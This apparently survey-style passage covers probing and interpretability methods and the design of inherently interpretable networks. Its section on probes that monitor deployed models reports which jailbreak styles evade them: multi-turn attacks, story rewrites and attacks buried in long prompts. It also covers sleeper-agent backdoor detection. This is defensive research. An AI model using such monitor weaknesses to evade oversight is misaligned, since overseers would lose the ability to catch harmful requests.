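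The idea of training classifiers on internal states predates the Amsterdam group's work. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies of word vectors. He also names several groups that developed it soon afterwards, including Alain and Bengio, who worked on image models. Most of the early language studies tested for single properties, such as tense or part of speech. The arithmetic experiment went further by testing for complete algorithms, step by step.

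### Subject-verb agreement in a language model

Giulianelli and colleagues applied diagnostic classifiers to the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on ordinary text, which has two layers of 650 units. They ran it on 1,000 sentences with five words between the subject and the verb, and labelled the activations at every word by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained ten classifiers, one for each of five components in each layer: the hidden state, the memory cell (which carries information over longer stretches) and three gates.

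Number was easiest to read from the second layer, especially from its hidden state and memory cell. The classifier for that memory cell was 91% accurate on sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65% accurate where the LSTM preferred the wrong one. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

Next they trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it on all the other positions, a technique borrowed from neuroscience. This tested whether the LSTM stored "plural" in the same form throughout the sentence, in which case a classifier trained at the subject would also work three words later. The classifiers for the subject and the verb transferred poorly, while those for the words in between worked fairly well on one another's data. The LSTM seems to store the information in one form around the subject and in a more stable form between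 the subject and the verb.

The same tests helped to locate the source of the LSTM's errors. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the following word, before any misleading noun (such as "cabinet" in "The keys on the cabinet") had appeared. The misleading noun also had a large effect, and after it the classifiers' accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information about the subject's number was gone, but accuracy below chance suggests that the state now encoded the number of the wrong noun.

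They then used the classifiers to change the network's behaviour. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, had the classifiers predict the number of the verb, and compared the prediction with the correct answer. If $h$ is the activation vector and $E$ the classifier's error, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence as usual. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the classifier's error, so the minus sign moves them towards the right answer. When the classifier is linear, this direction is simply its weight vector, and the step amounts to adding or subtracting a little "plural".

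The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set contained only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. The researchers also had to supply the correct grammatical number each time, so the method can't improve the model in normal use. But the experiment showed that the information the classifiers had found could affect the choice of verb several words later. The change also made number easier to read from the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

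This experiment combined reading and intervention two years before the circuits articles began appearing in Distill. Barez and colleagues credit it as the first to show that a trained probe can steer a model. It differs from activation patching mainly in that the researchers calculated the new activation from a classifier instead of copying it from another sentence.

### When the probe learns the task

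A probe's high accuracy can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task itself. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's activations. If the activations only identify each word, the probe can memorise that "cabinet" is a noun and "the" is an article. It will then score well even if the model does not represent nouns or articles.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these tags. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. They then calculated

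$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of part-of-speech accuracy.

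Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer appears to represent parts of speech slightly better than its second when judged by the accuracy of a linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%). But the second layer has higher selectivity, at 31.4, so the first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify there.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. They pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor match for real language. They also objected more fundamentally to simple probes, arguing that activations normally retain as much information as the sentence itself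 and that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. But by that measure, nearly everything that one could work out from the sentence would count as encoded, so we would learn very little about the model.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the confound they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly when transplanted. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the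 probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

### How much effort the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to avoid choosing between simple and powerful probes. Both were at Edinburgh and Amsterdam. They measured how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short when the activations contain a clear pattern, but long when the probe has to memorise the labels, even if the probe ends up accurate.

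One version of the measure sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model, trains a probe on them, uses it to compress the next block, retrains it on everything sent so far, and continues. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

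where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after it has trained on the first $t_i$ examples, $x$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the labels. A probe that learns quickly assigns high probability to the correct labels from early on, which keeps the sum small.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that had low selectivity. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would wrongly suggest that the layer encodes random tags better. The message length was correctly shorter for parts of speech, at 173 kilobits against 302 for random tags. One layer up, the gap widened to 96 against 515. Message length was also stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a probe of the right size.

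Both approaches help to show that a property is easy to find in the activations, but neither can show that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value for a property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from these models' activations.

### Removing the information

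Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting what a probe had found. If a linear probe has the weight vector $w$, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{w\,w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

removes everything along that direction. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers trained and removed probes repeatedly until a linear probe could do no better than guess the most common label. They then measured how well the model still performed its normal task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

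They tried this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, which it did correctly about 57% of the time on their data. Probes identified broad parts of speech with 84% accuracy and the beginnings of phrases with 86%, well above the 32% and 59% expected from always guessing the most common label. But part-of-speech information mattered much more to BERT's predictions. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy to 33%, compared with 55% when random directions were removed. Removing information about phrase beginnings hardly changed the accuracy.

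The random control also showed a limit of the method. Grammatical relations between words have 41 labels, and erasing them required removing so many directions that random removal did exactly as much damage, with accuracy falling to 4.67% in both cases. Elazar and colleagues reported that probe accuracy and importance were uncorrelated across their six properties. With so few properties, this is weak evidence about probes in general, but the phrase markers alone show that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when the model does not use it at that point.

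Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) returned to subject-verb agreement with this technique in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Ordinary probes could read the number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer of BERT, so they could not show where the model passes this information from one to the other. Removing the information showed that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, but uses separate directions for nouns and verbs. The transfer takes place between the third and eighth of its 12 layers, and most of the information travels through other words in the sentence instead of going straight from subject to verb.

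Barez and colleagues caution that removing the target property may damage other information or leave some of the property behind, and that if performance does not change, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. An intervention is still much better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the property. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses that researchers then test by intervention. Giulianelli and colleagues also probed first and then intervened.

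### Probes that monitor deployed models

AI labs now use probes mostly as detectors, which have to give correct warnings but don't have to show what causes the model's behaviour. In a well-known example from 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They averaged the activations for "yes" and "no" answers separately, using questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although none of the examples used to compute it contained the trigger. They suspected that many other directions would also have worked because triggered and normal prompts were so far apart. This makes the result less impressive as a discovery about deception, but the probe is still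 useful for detection.

Probes are attractive in deployed systems mainly because they add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter model as a monitor would take about 8 billion operations per token.

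#### Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design multiplies each token's activations by a learned weight vector and averages the results over the prompt. It works tolerably on short prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers hid in very long ones, because the average included so many other tokens. The long prompts were near Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of the tokens averaged.

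Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this but creates the opposite problem, because a long harmless prompt offers many chances for one token to score high. One probe of this kind caught every long attack and flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It builds on the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced while comparing probes with sparse autoencoders. A small network processes each token's activations and produces a score $v_j$ and an importance weight $\alpha_j$. The probe averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average:

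$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

For comparison, Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts. The error rates were as follows:

| Test set | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
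| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
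| Attacks rewritten as stories by an AI | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the full model and performs almost as well overall. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over a conversation and more than 40% of those disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues got the best results when the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a slightly lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini.

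#### Claude

Anthropic's system watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scores the conversation continuously as Claude writes. Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe linear but gave it the activations of all layers at once. The difficulty was in training it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that has to call every token harmful will learn the wrong lesson from them. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one stray token from raising the alarm, and weighted the training error at each position $t$ by

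$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Positions that already look harmless count for almost nothing, so the probe can call the opening paragraphs harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

When the researchers set this probe to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts got past it. That was nearly as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The researchers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so they didn't test whether the probe works on the very long prompts where Google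 DeepMind's simplest design failed.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers made roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability.

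#### New data and updated models

Probes used for monitoring may also learn their training data instead of the property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models recognised harmful prompts with 99–100% accuracy on data like their training set, but caught only between 7.5% and 34% on two other collections of harmful prompts. The study suggests that the probes had picked up on the wording of particular datasets. Not all probes fail this way, since the linear probe that Smith and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind was almost perfect on unfamiliar datasets. But accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use. Kramár and colleagues found that they needed varied training data as well as a better design.

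Model updates can also disrupt a working probe. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an update may leave a probe's AUROC almost unchanged but shift all its scores, so the old threshold produces many more false alarms or far fewer. A developer who checks only the AUROC will miss most of these failures. Measuring false alarms on a trusted set of harmless prompts detects most of these failures, and resetting the threshold on such prompts restores the intended false-alarm rate.

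### Stated hypotheses and proposed features

Researchers choose a probe's labels, and so their hypothesis, before the experiment starts, which makes failure informative. Hupkes and colleagues tested the recursive and cumulative strategies in the same way, and the recursive one did much worse. When researchers name a sparse autoencoder's feature, the name is also a hypothesis, but they choose it after finding the feature, so it needs a separate test on texts that weren't used to choose it.

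An autoencoder, unlike a probe, can turn up something nobody thought to look for. In the arithmetic experiment, the classifiers showed that the cumulative strategy fitted right-branching expressions badly, but they couldn't show what the network was doing instead, because nobody had written down a third strategy to test. Researchers might find one with an autoencoder if its features include the relevant quantity. They can't count on this, because Korznikov and colleagues found that leading designs missed most of the true features in artificial data. For the same reason, a feature's absence from an autoencoder is poor evidence that the model lacks it. A failed probe is easier to interpret, since the researcher can at least test the same property with more data or a more powerful probe.

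A probe's weight vector and an autoencoder's feature are both directions in activation space. Researchers can therefore test whether the model uses what a probe or an autoencoder has found by adding or removing either direction and seeing whether the output changes.

For monitoring, a probe is usually the clear choice over an autoencoder. A developer who wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks can collect and label examples, and a probe trained on them will use whatever in the activations best separates the two groups. An autoencoder may discard the detail that matters for this distinction, as it seems to have done in Smith and colleagues' test. The case for autoencoders is stronger in an open-ended audit, where investigators suspect that training has changed a model but don't know how, and so have no labels to train a probe on.

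## B-cos networks and models built to be interpretable

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are all used to study networks that have already been trained. The B-cos researchers in Saarbrücken instead changed the network's arithmetic so that training would produce a model people could interpret. OpenAI researchers later had a similar aim when they forced almost all of a transformer's weights to zero. The two designs give very different kinds of explanation.

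### How a B-cos unit works

The weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes from its input $x$ and its weights $w$ depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, w)$$

A large output can therefore mean that the weights point in the same direction as the input, or just that the weights are large. Böhle and colleagues removed the second possibility by rescaling the weights to length 1. They also made the angle matter more by raising the cosine to a power $B$:

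$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\;\text{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

The last factor keeps the sign of the cosine. With $B = 1$, the formula gives an ordinary linear unit whose weights have length 1. For the input $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $B = 2$, the outputs are:

| Weights | Cosine | Linear unit | B-cos unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
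| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Poor alignment reduces the output of a B-cos unit more than that of an ordinary unit. In an ordinary unit, training can also make up for poor alignment by enlarging the weights. Weights of (2, 0), for example, would give 6, which is more than the aligned weights in the table give. A B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that maximum only when the weights point in the same direction as the input.

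Böhle and colleagues trained their classifiers with a loss that rewards a high score for the correct class and low scores for the others. Because every unit's output has an upper limit, the network can reach a high score only if the weights in each layer align well with their inputs. No weight vector can match every picture of a dog, so training favours weights that match patterns that recur in pictures of dogs.

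They illustrated the effect with two small classification problems. Both contained the same cluster of red points, but the position of the other class differed. The best weights for a linear classifier also differed between the problems, because they depend on the boundary between the classes. With a large $B$, the best weights pointed towards the red cluster in both problems. A B-cos weight vector thus describes what a class looks like more than how it differs from other classes.

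### One matrix for each input

The B-cos formula can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \left(|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\, w\right) \cdot x$$

In the first row of the table, the cosine of 0.6 shrinks the weights from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0), and (0.6, 0) times (3, 4) gives 1.8. A whole layer is then a matrix $\tilde{W}_j(a_j)$ multiplied by its input $a_j$, and a network of $L$ layers is a product of such matrices:

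$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

Suppose the first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the second layer has one unit, with weights (0.6, 0.8). For the input (3, 4) and $B = 2$, the first layer outputs 1.8 and 5, and the second outputs 4.86. Multiplying the two layers' input-dependent matrices gives the single row (0.803, 0.612). The first input number contributes 0.803 × 3 = 2.41 and the second contributes 0.612 × 4 = 2.45, which add up to the final output.

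An image classifier has one such row for each class. Researchers can multiply the row by the image to get each pixel's contribution to that class, or display the row as a colour picture, which often resembles the object. They encode each pixel as six numbers, its red, green and blue values and one minus each of these, because with the usual three a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute to any class.

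Ordinary networks with ReLU units also reduce to a matrix for each input, since a ReLU either passes a value on or blocks it. But their layers usually add biases, constants that belong to no part of the input, so the contributions from the input don't add up to the output. The rows of the matrix also tend to look like noise, because nothing in training pushes the weights to align with recognisable patterns. B-cos networks have no biases and are designed so that training encourages this alignment.

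The journal version, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extended the design to transformers that process images. Attention fits the design easily because once a head has computed its proportions, its output is a weighted sum, and the proportions become numbers in the matrix. Anthropic's attribution graphs treat attention patterns the same way, so neither method explains why a head attended where it did.

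### Accuracy and localisation

The first B-cos networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary versions on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11, but fell from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34, from 74.4% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for InceptionNet. With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet-121 matched the ordinary one. The extra arithmetic increased training and running time by up to 60%, though Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce this.

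Increasing $B$ usually makes the explanations clearer but the network less flexible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$. A low $B$ can also reduce performance if the network has no other source of non-linearity. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to networks that classify molecules and other graphs, reports that raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improved the F1 score on one set of molecules from 0.581 to 0.703. Raising $B$ further slightly reduced performance on the real datasets, and the B-cos versions still performed moderately worse than ordinary networks.

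Böhle and colleagues scored the explanations with the grid pointing game. They combined nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid, asked for an explanation of each class in turn, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct image. An explanation that spread its attribution evenly would score 11%. On 500 grids, the B-cos explanations came close to a perfect score. They beat every post hoc method tested on the same networks, and none of these methods did better on the ordinary networks. The comparison included gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, but Böhle and colleagues do not list relevance propagation among the methods tested.

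The test is objective but fairly easy, because the grids contain only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. An explanation could score 100% by highlighting a watermark in the right image, so a good score doesn't show that it has found the right reason for the classification. A low score can also come from the network rather than the explanation, if the network's score for "dog" depends on the neighbouring images.

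### Converting trained models

Training every network from scratch would make the design impractical for large models. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed that researchers can convert existing networks instead. An ordinary network is already close to a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and added biases. The researchers split each colour weight in the first layer into two halves with opposite signs, so that the layer accepts six channels and gives the same results as before. They kept the ReLU units. They also left the weights at their original lengths, because the normalisation layers that usually follow would cancel any rescaling. Then they set $B$ to 2, removed the biases and trained the network further.

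Removing the biases made this kind of explanation work much better, with almost no change in accuracy. A converted ResNet-18 that kept its biases reached 71.2% accuracy and scored 47.2% on the grid test, while one without them reached 71.5% and scored 87.6%. The original network had scored 21.4% on the same test.

Arya and colleagues converted twelve models, including these:

| Model | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
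|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti (smallest vision transformer) | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

Conversion beat training from scratch for ten of the twelve models, and those ten caught up with the scratch-trained versions 5.2 times faster on average. Five also became more accurate than the originals, though some of that gain may come from additional training that the originals did not receive. The ResNet-50 with newer weights was the most accurate model before conversion and lost the most accuracy, 3.6 points, so the small losses elsewhere may not carry over to models that developers have tuned more heavily.

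They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The converted version came closer to the original's accuracy than an earlier method that attached a B-cos network to CLIP by a linear map, but explanations of its normal output were spread widely over the image. The sharpest heatmaps came from a modified output that gave more weight to the parts of the image most similar to the text, so they explain the modified score exactly but CLIP's usual score only indirectly.

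*Align Once to Explain*, a 2026 conference paper, converts large vision models into B-cos networks by aligning features once, without labelled data, and then reuses the result for many tasks. On ImageNet, the converted ViT-B/16 was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than one converted by the earlier method. The approach also needed 100 to 1,000 times less data than training from scratch, which was the only way to obtain a B-cos network in 2022.

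### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues adapted BERT and two similar models for three classification tasks. They removed the biases and the final activation function, set $B$ to 1.5, and combined the conversion with ordinary fine-tuning. The B-cos version of BERT was about one percentage point less accurate than the standard version on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 89.85%. Twenty epochs of additional pre-training on plain text raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.75% but required much more computation.

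To test faithfulness, they masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's probability for its chosen class fell. Averaged over different amounts of masking, the drops were:

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.16 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| Best post hoc method on B-cos BERT | 57.99 | 70.05 | 44.93 |
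| B-cos explanation on B-cos BERT | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average advantage of 14.63 points over the best methods on ordinary BERT. That comparison also reflects a difference between the models, because a model that relies on fewer words will react more strongly when those words are removed. The second row is a fairer baseline because it concerns the same model. The B-cos explanations still lead it clearly, by about 6, 5 and 15 points.

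Another test joined pieces of text from different classes and checked whether each explanation picked out the right piece. B-cos explanations scored highest on news topics and hate speech, but on film reviews a method based on random sampling, applied to ordinary BERT, scored slightly higher (71.29 against 70.27). Five annotators rated 50 examples and found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning. Agreement with human reasoning is desirable in a product but isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a model's output may depend on features that no annotator would accept as reasons.

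The B-cos explanations were also quick to compute, taking 0.08 seconds for 100 film reviews, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest strong alternative and 37 seconds for the sampling method.

However, conversion can make a model's behaviour worse. In the hate-speech data, 49% of test examples containing the word "black" were labelled positive. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them positive, B-cos BERT 57%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ nearly 74%. Under strong pressure to align, the model relied on fewer words and more heavily on "black". The explanations might help a developer notice this problem, but the conversion had made it worse.

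All of these models classify whole texts. Wang and colleagues leave other architectures and tasks to future work, so their results don't show whether the method would work for a model that writes text, or whether it would explain the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

### How much the matrix explains

The contributions given by a B-cos network's matrix add up exactly to the output, but they do not necessarily predict what would happen if the input changed. *COMIX* (2025), which builds explanations from typical image parts on top of B-cos networks, therefore claims too much when it describes the behaviour of such a network as fully interpretable.

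The unit with weights (1, 0) shows this. For the input (3, 4), the explanation attributes the whole output of 1.8 to the first number and nothing to the second. But setting the second number to 0 raises the output to 3, because the second number had been turning the input away from the weights and lowering the cosine. The explanation leaves out this effect because it treats the cosine factor as a constant.

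Another exact way to divide the output is to multiply each input number by its true gradient, which does take the changing cosine into account. This gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 and correctly show that the second number lowers the output. An exact total is therefore not enough to show which explanation is right.

Holding the factors constant works better on the available tests. Wang and colleagues multiplied the input by the gradient on the same B-cos BERT. This method scored 48% on news texts joined together, while the B-cos explanation scored 88%. Holding the factors constant seems to remove a lot of noise. Researchers who adapt relevance propagation to transformers make a similar choice, and the main argument for it is also that the results are better.

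The matrix also changes with the input. If the input to the small two-layer network changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the row changes from (0.803, 0.612) to (0.940, 0.614). Understanding how the network behaves in general requires knowing how the row changes, and no single row contains that information. Multiplying the matrices also merges the intermediate steps. In the original example, the first number contributed 2.41, of which 1.03 passed through one hidden unit and 1.38 through the other, and the combined matrix no longer separates these two routes.

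Böhle and colleagues answer that the explanation is meant for individual decisions, and that the row has a clear meaning because it consists of the learned weights that best match the input. Their method can also explain any unit in any layer, since each has its own row. In a late layer of DenseNet-121, they found units for wheels, faces and eyes, which responded to these despite changes in colour, size and pose. Several other units responded to watermarks. They checked the first 100 images for each unit they displayed, but these units may be unusually clear.

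### Concepts inside a B-cos network

Later work from Saarbrücken concedes part of the objection. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, write that B-cos explanations show which pixels matter but not which concepts the model uses. They therefore inserted sparse autoencoders into trained B-cos image networks. The autoencoders have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position. Because the encoders have no biases, the exact bookkeeping carries through in both directions:

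$$\text{class score} = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k, \qquad \text{activation of concept } k = \sum_p \text{contribution of pixel } p$$

For one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The network classifies another picture, of basketball, as volleyball. The ordinary B-cos heatmaps for the two sports don't reveal why, but the concepts help explain the mistake. A ball, a jersey, a person in a shirt and a set of limbs support both classes, and only a few concepts distinguish them.

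This comes much closer to an attribution graph, especially because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can also compute how concepts in an early layer contribute to those in a later one. The main difference is that Anthropic's researchers add an error term to restore whatever their transcoder misses, while FaCT passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the network. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is therefore lost to the classifier too. The resulting explanation is exact, but it applies to a network that is up to 3 percentage points less accurate than the original B-cos network.

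The researchers tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures, such as gradients. In one early layer, deleting a few concepts made the score collapse suddenly, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. Those concepts are important to the network but do little to explain why it chose one class over another.

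In one study, 38 volunteers rated randomly chosen FaCT concepts as far more interpretable than randomly chosen units of B-cos networks. This suggests that many ordinary B-cos units are hard to understand, unlike the earlier examples of wheels and faces. Adding heatmaps to the example images raised ratings most for early-layer concepts, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

Naming the concepts is still uncertain. An automatic labelling method gave sensible names to the ball and the jersey in the basketball picture, but labelled the person in a shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". A concept's label may therefore be wrong even when the arithmetic linking the concept to the class score is exact.

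### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's attempt to build an interpretable language model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

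The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

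The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal makes the matching mark a more likely output. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes.

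A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and should cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure in the complete model is better evidence for the explanation than the usual faithfulness score, which Geng and colleagues found can favour the wrong circuit.

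The researchers explained only three circuits in this detail. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the network's remaining weights have an understandable function, far more than in dense models. The related Weightpedia project counts a weight as understood only if someone could write a short program that predicts when the weight matters.

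The neurons are not always simple, though. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a neuron in OpenAI's model that is strongly positive for the keyword "for" and strongly negative for the function "sorted". The researchers' public viewer therefore labels positive and negative activations separately. They warn that the viewer has not yet been fully validated.

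### Cost, scale and kind of explanation

| | B-cos networks | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation contains | The contribution of each pixel, word or concept to one output | The neurons and connections that carry out a task |
| Where it applies | One input | The inputs of one narrow task |
| Human effort | None for a heatmap; concepts need names | About a day for each circuit |
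| Loss of performance | From a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 3.6 for converted ImageNet models; about 1 to 4 points for BERT | Worse prediction as more weights become zero, partly offset by a larger model |
| Computing cost | Up to 60% more time in the first version | Very inefficient to train and run |
| Scale reached | Large image classifiers, CLIP and BERT-sized text classifiers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights, trained on Python |
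| Use with existing models | Conversion by further training | Early experiments with a sparse stand-in |

The connections in a weight-sparse circuit are the network's actual weights, so they stay the same for every input, whereas a B-cos matrix changes with the input. This is why Gao and colleagues could predict the failure on long lists, which a B-cos heatmap of a single list would not have revealed. With a B-cos network, however, researchers can immediately get an explanation of any decision, and they can do so on tasks of practical use.

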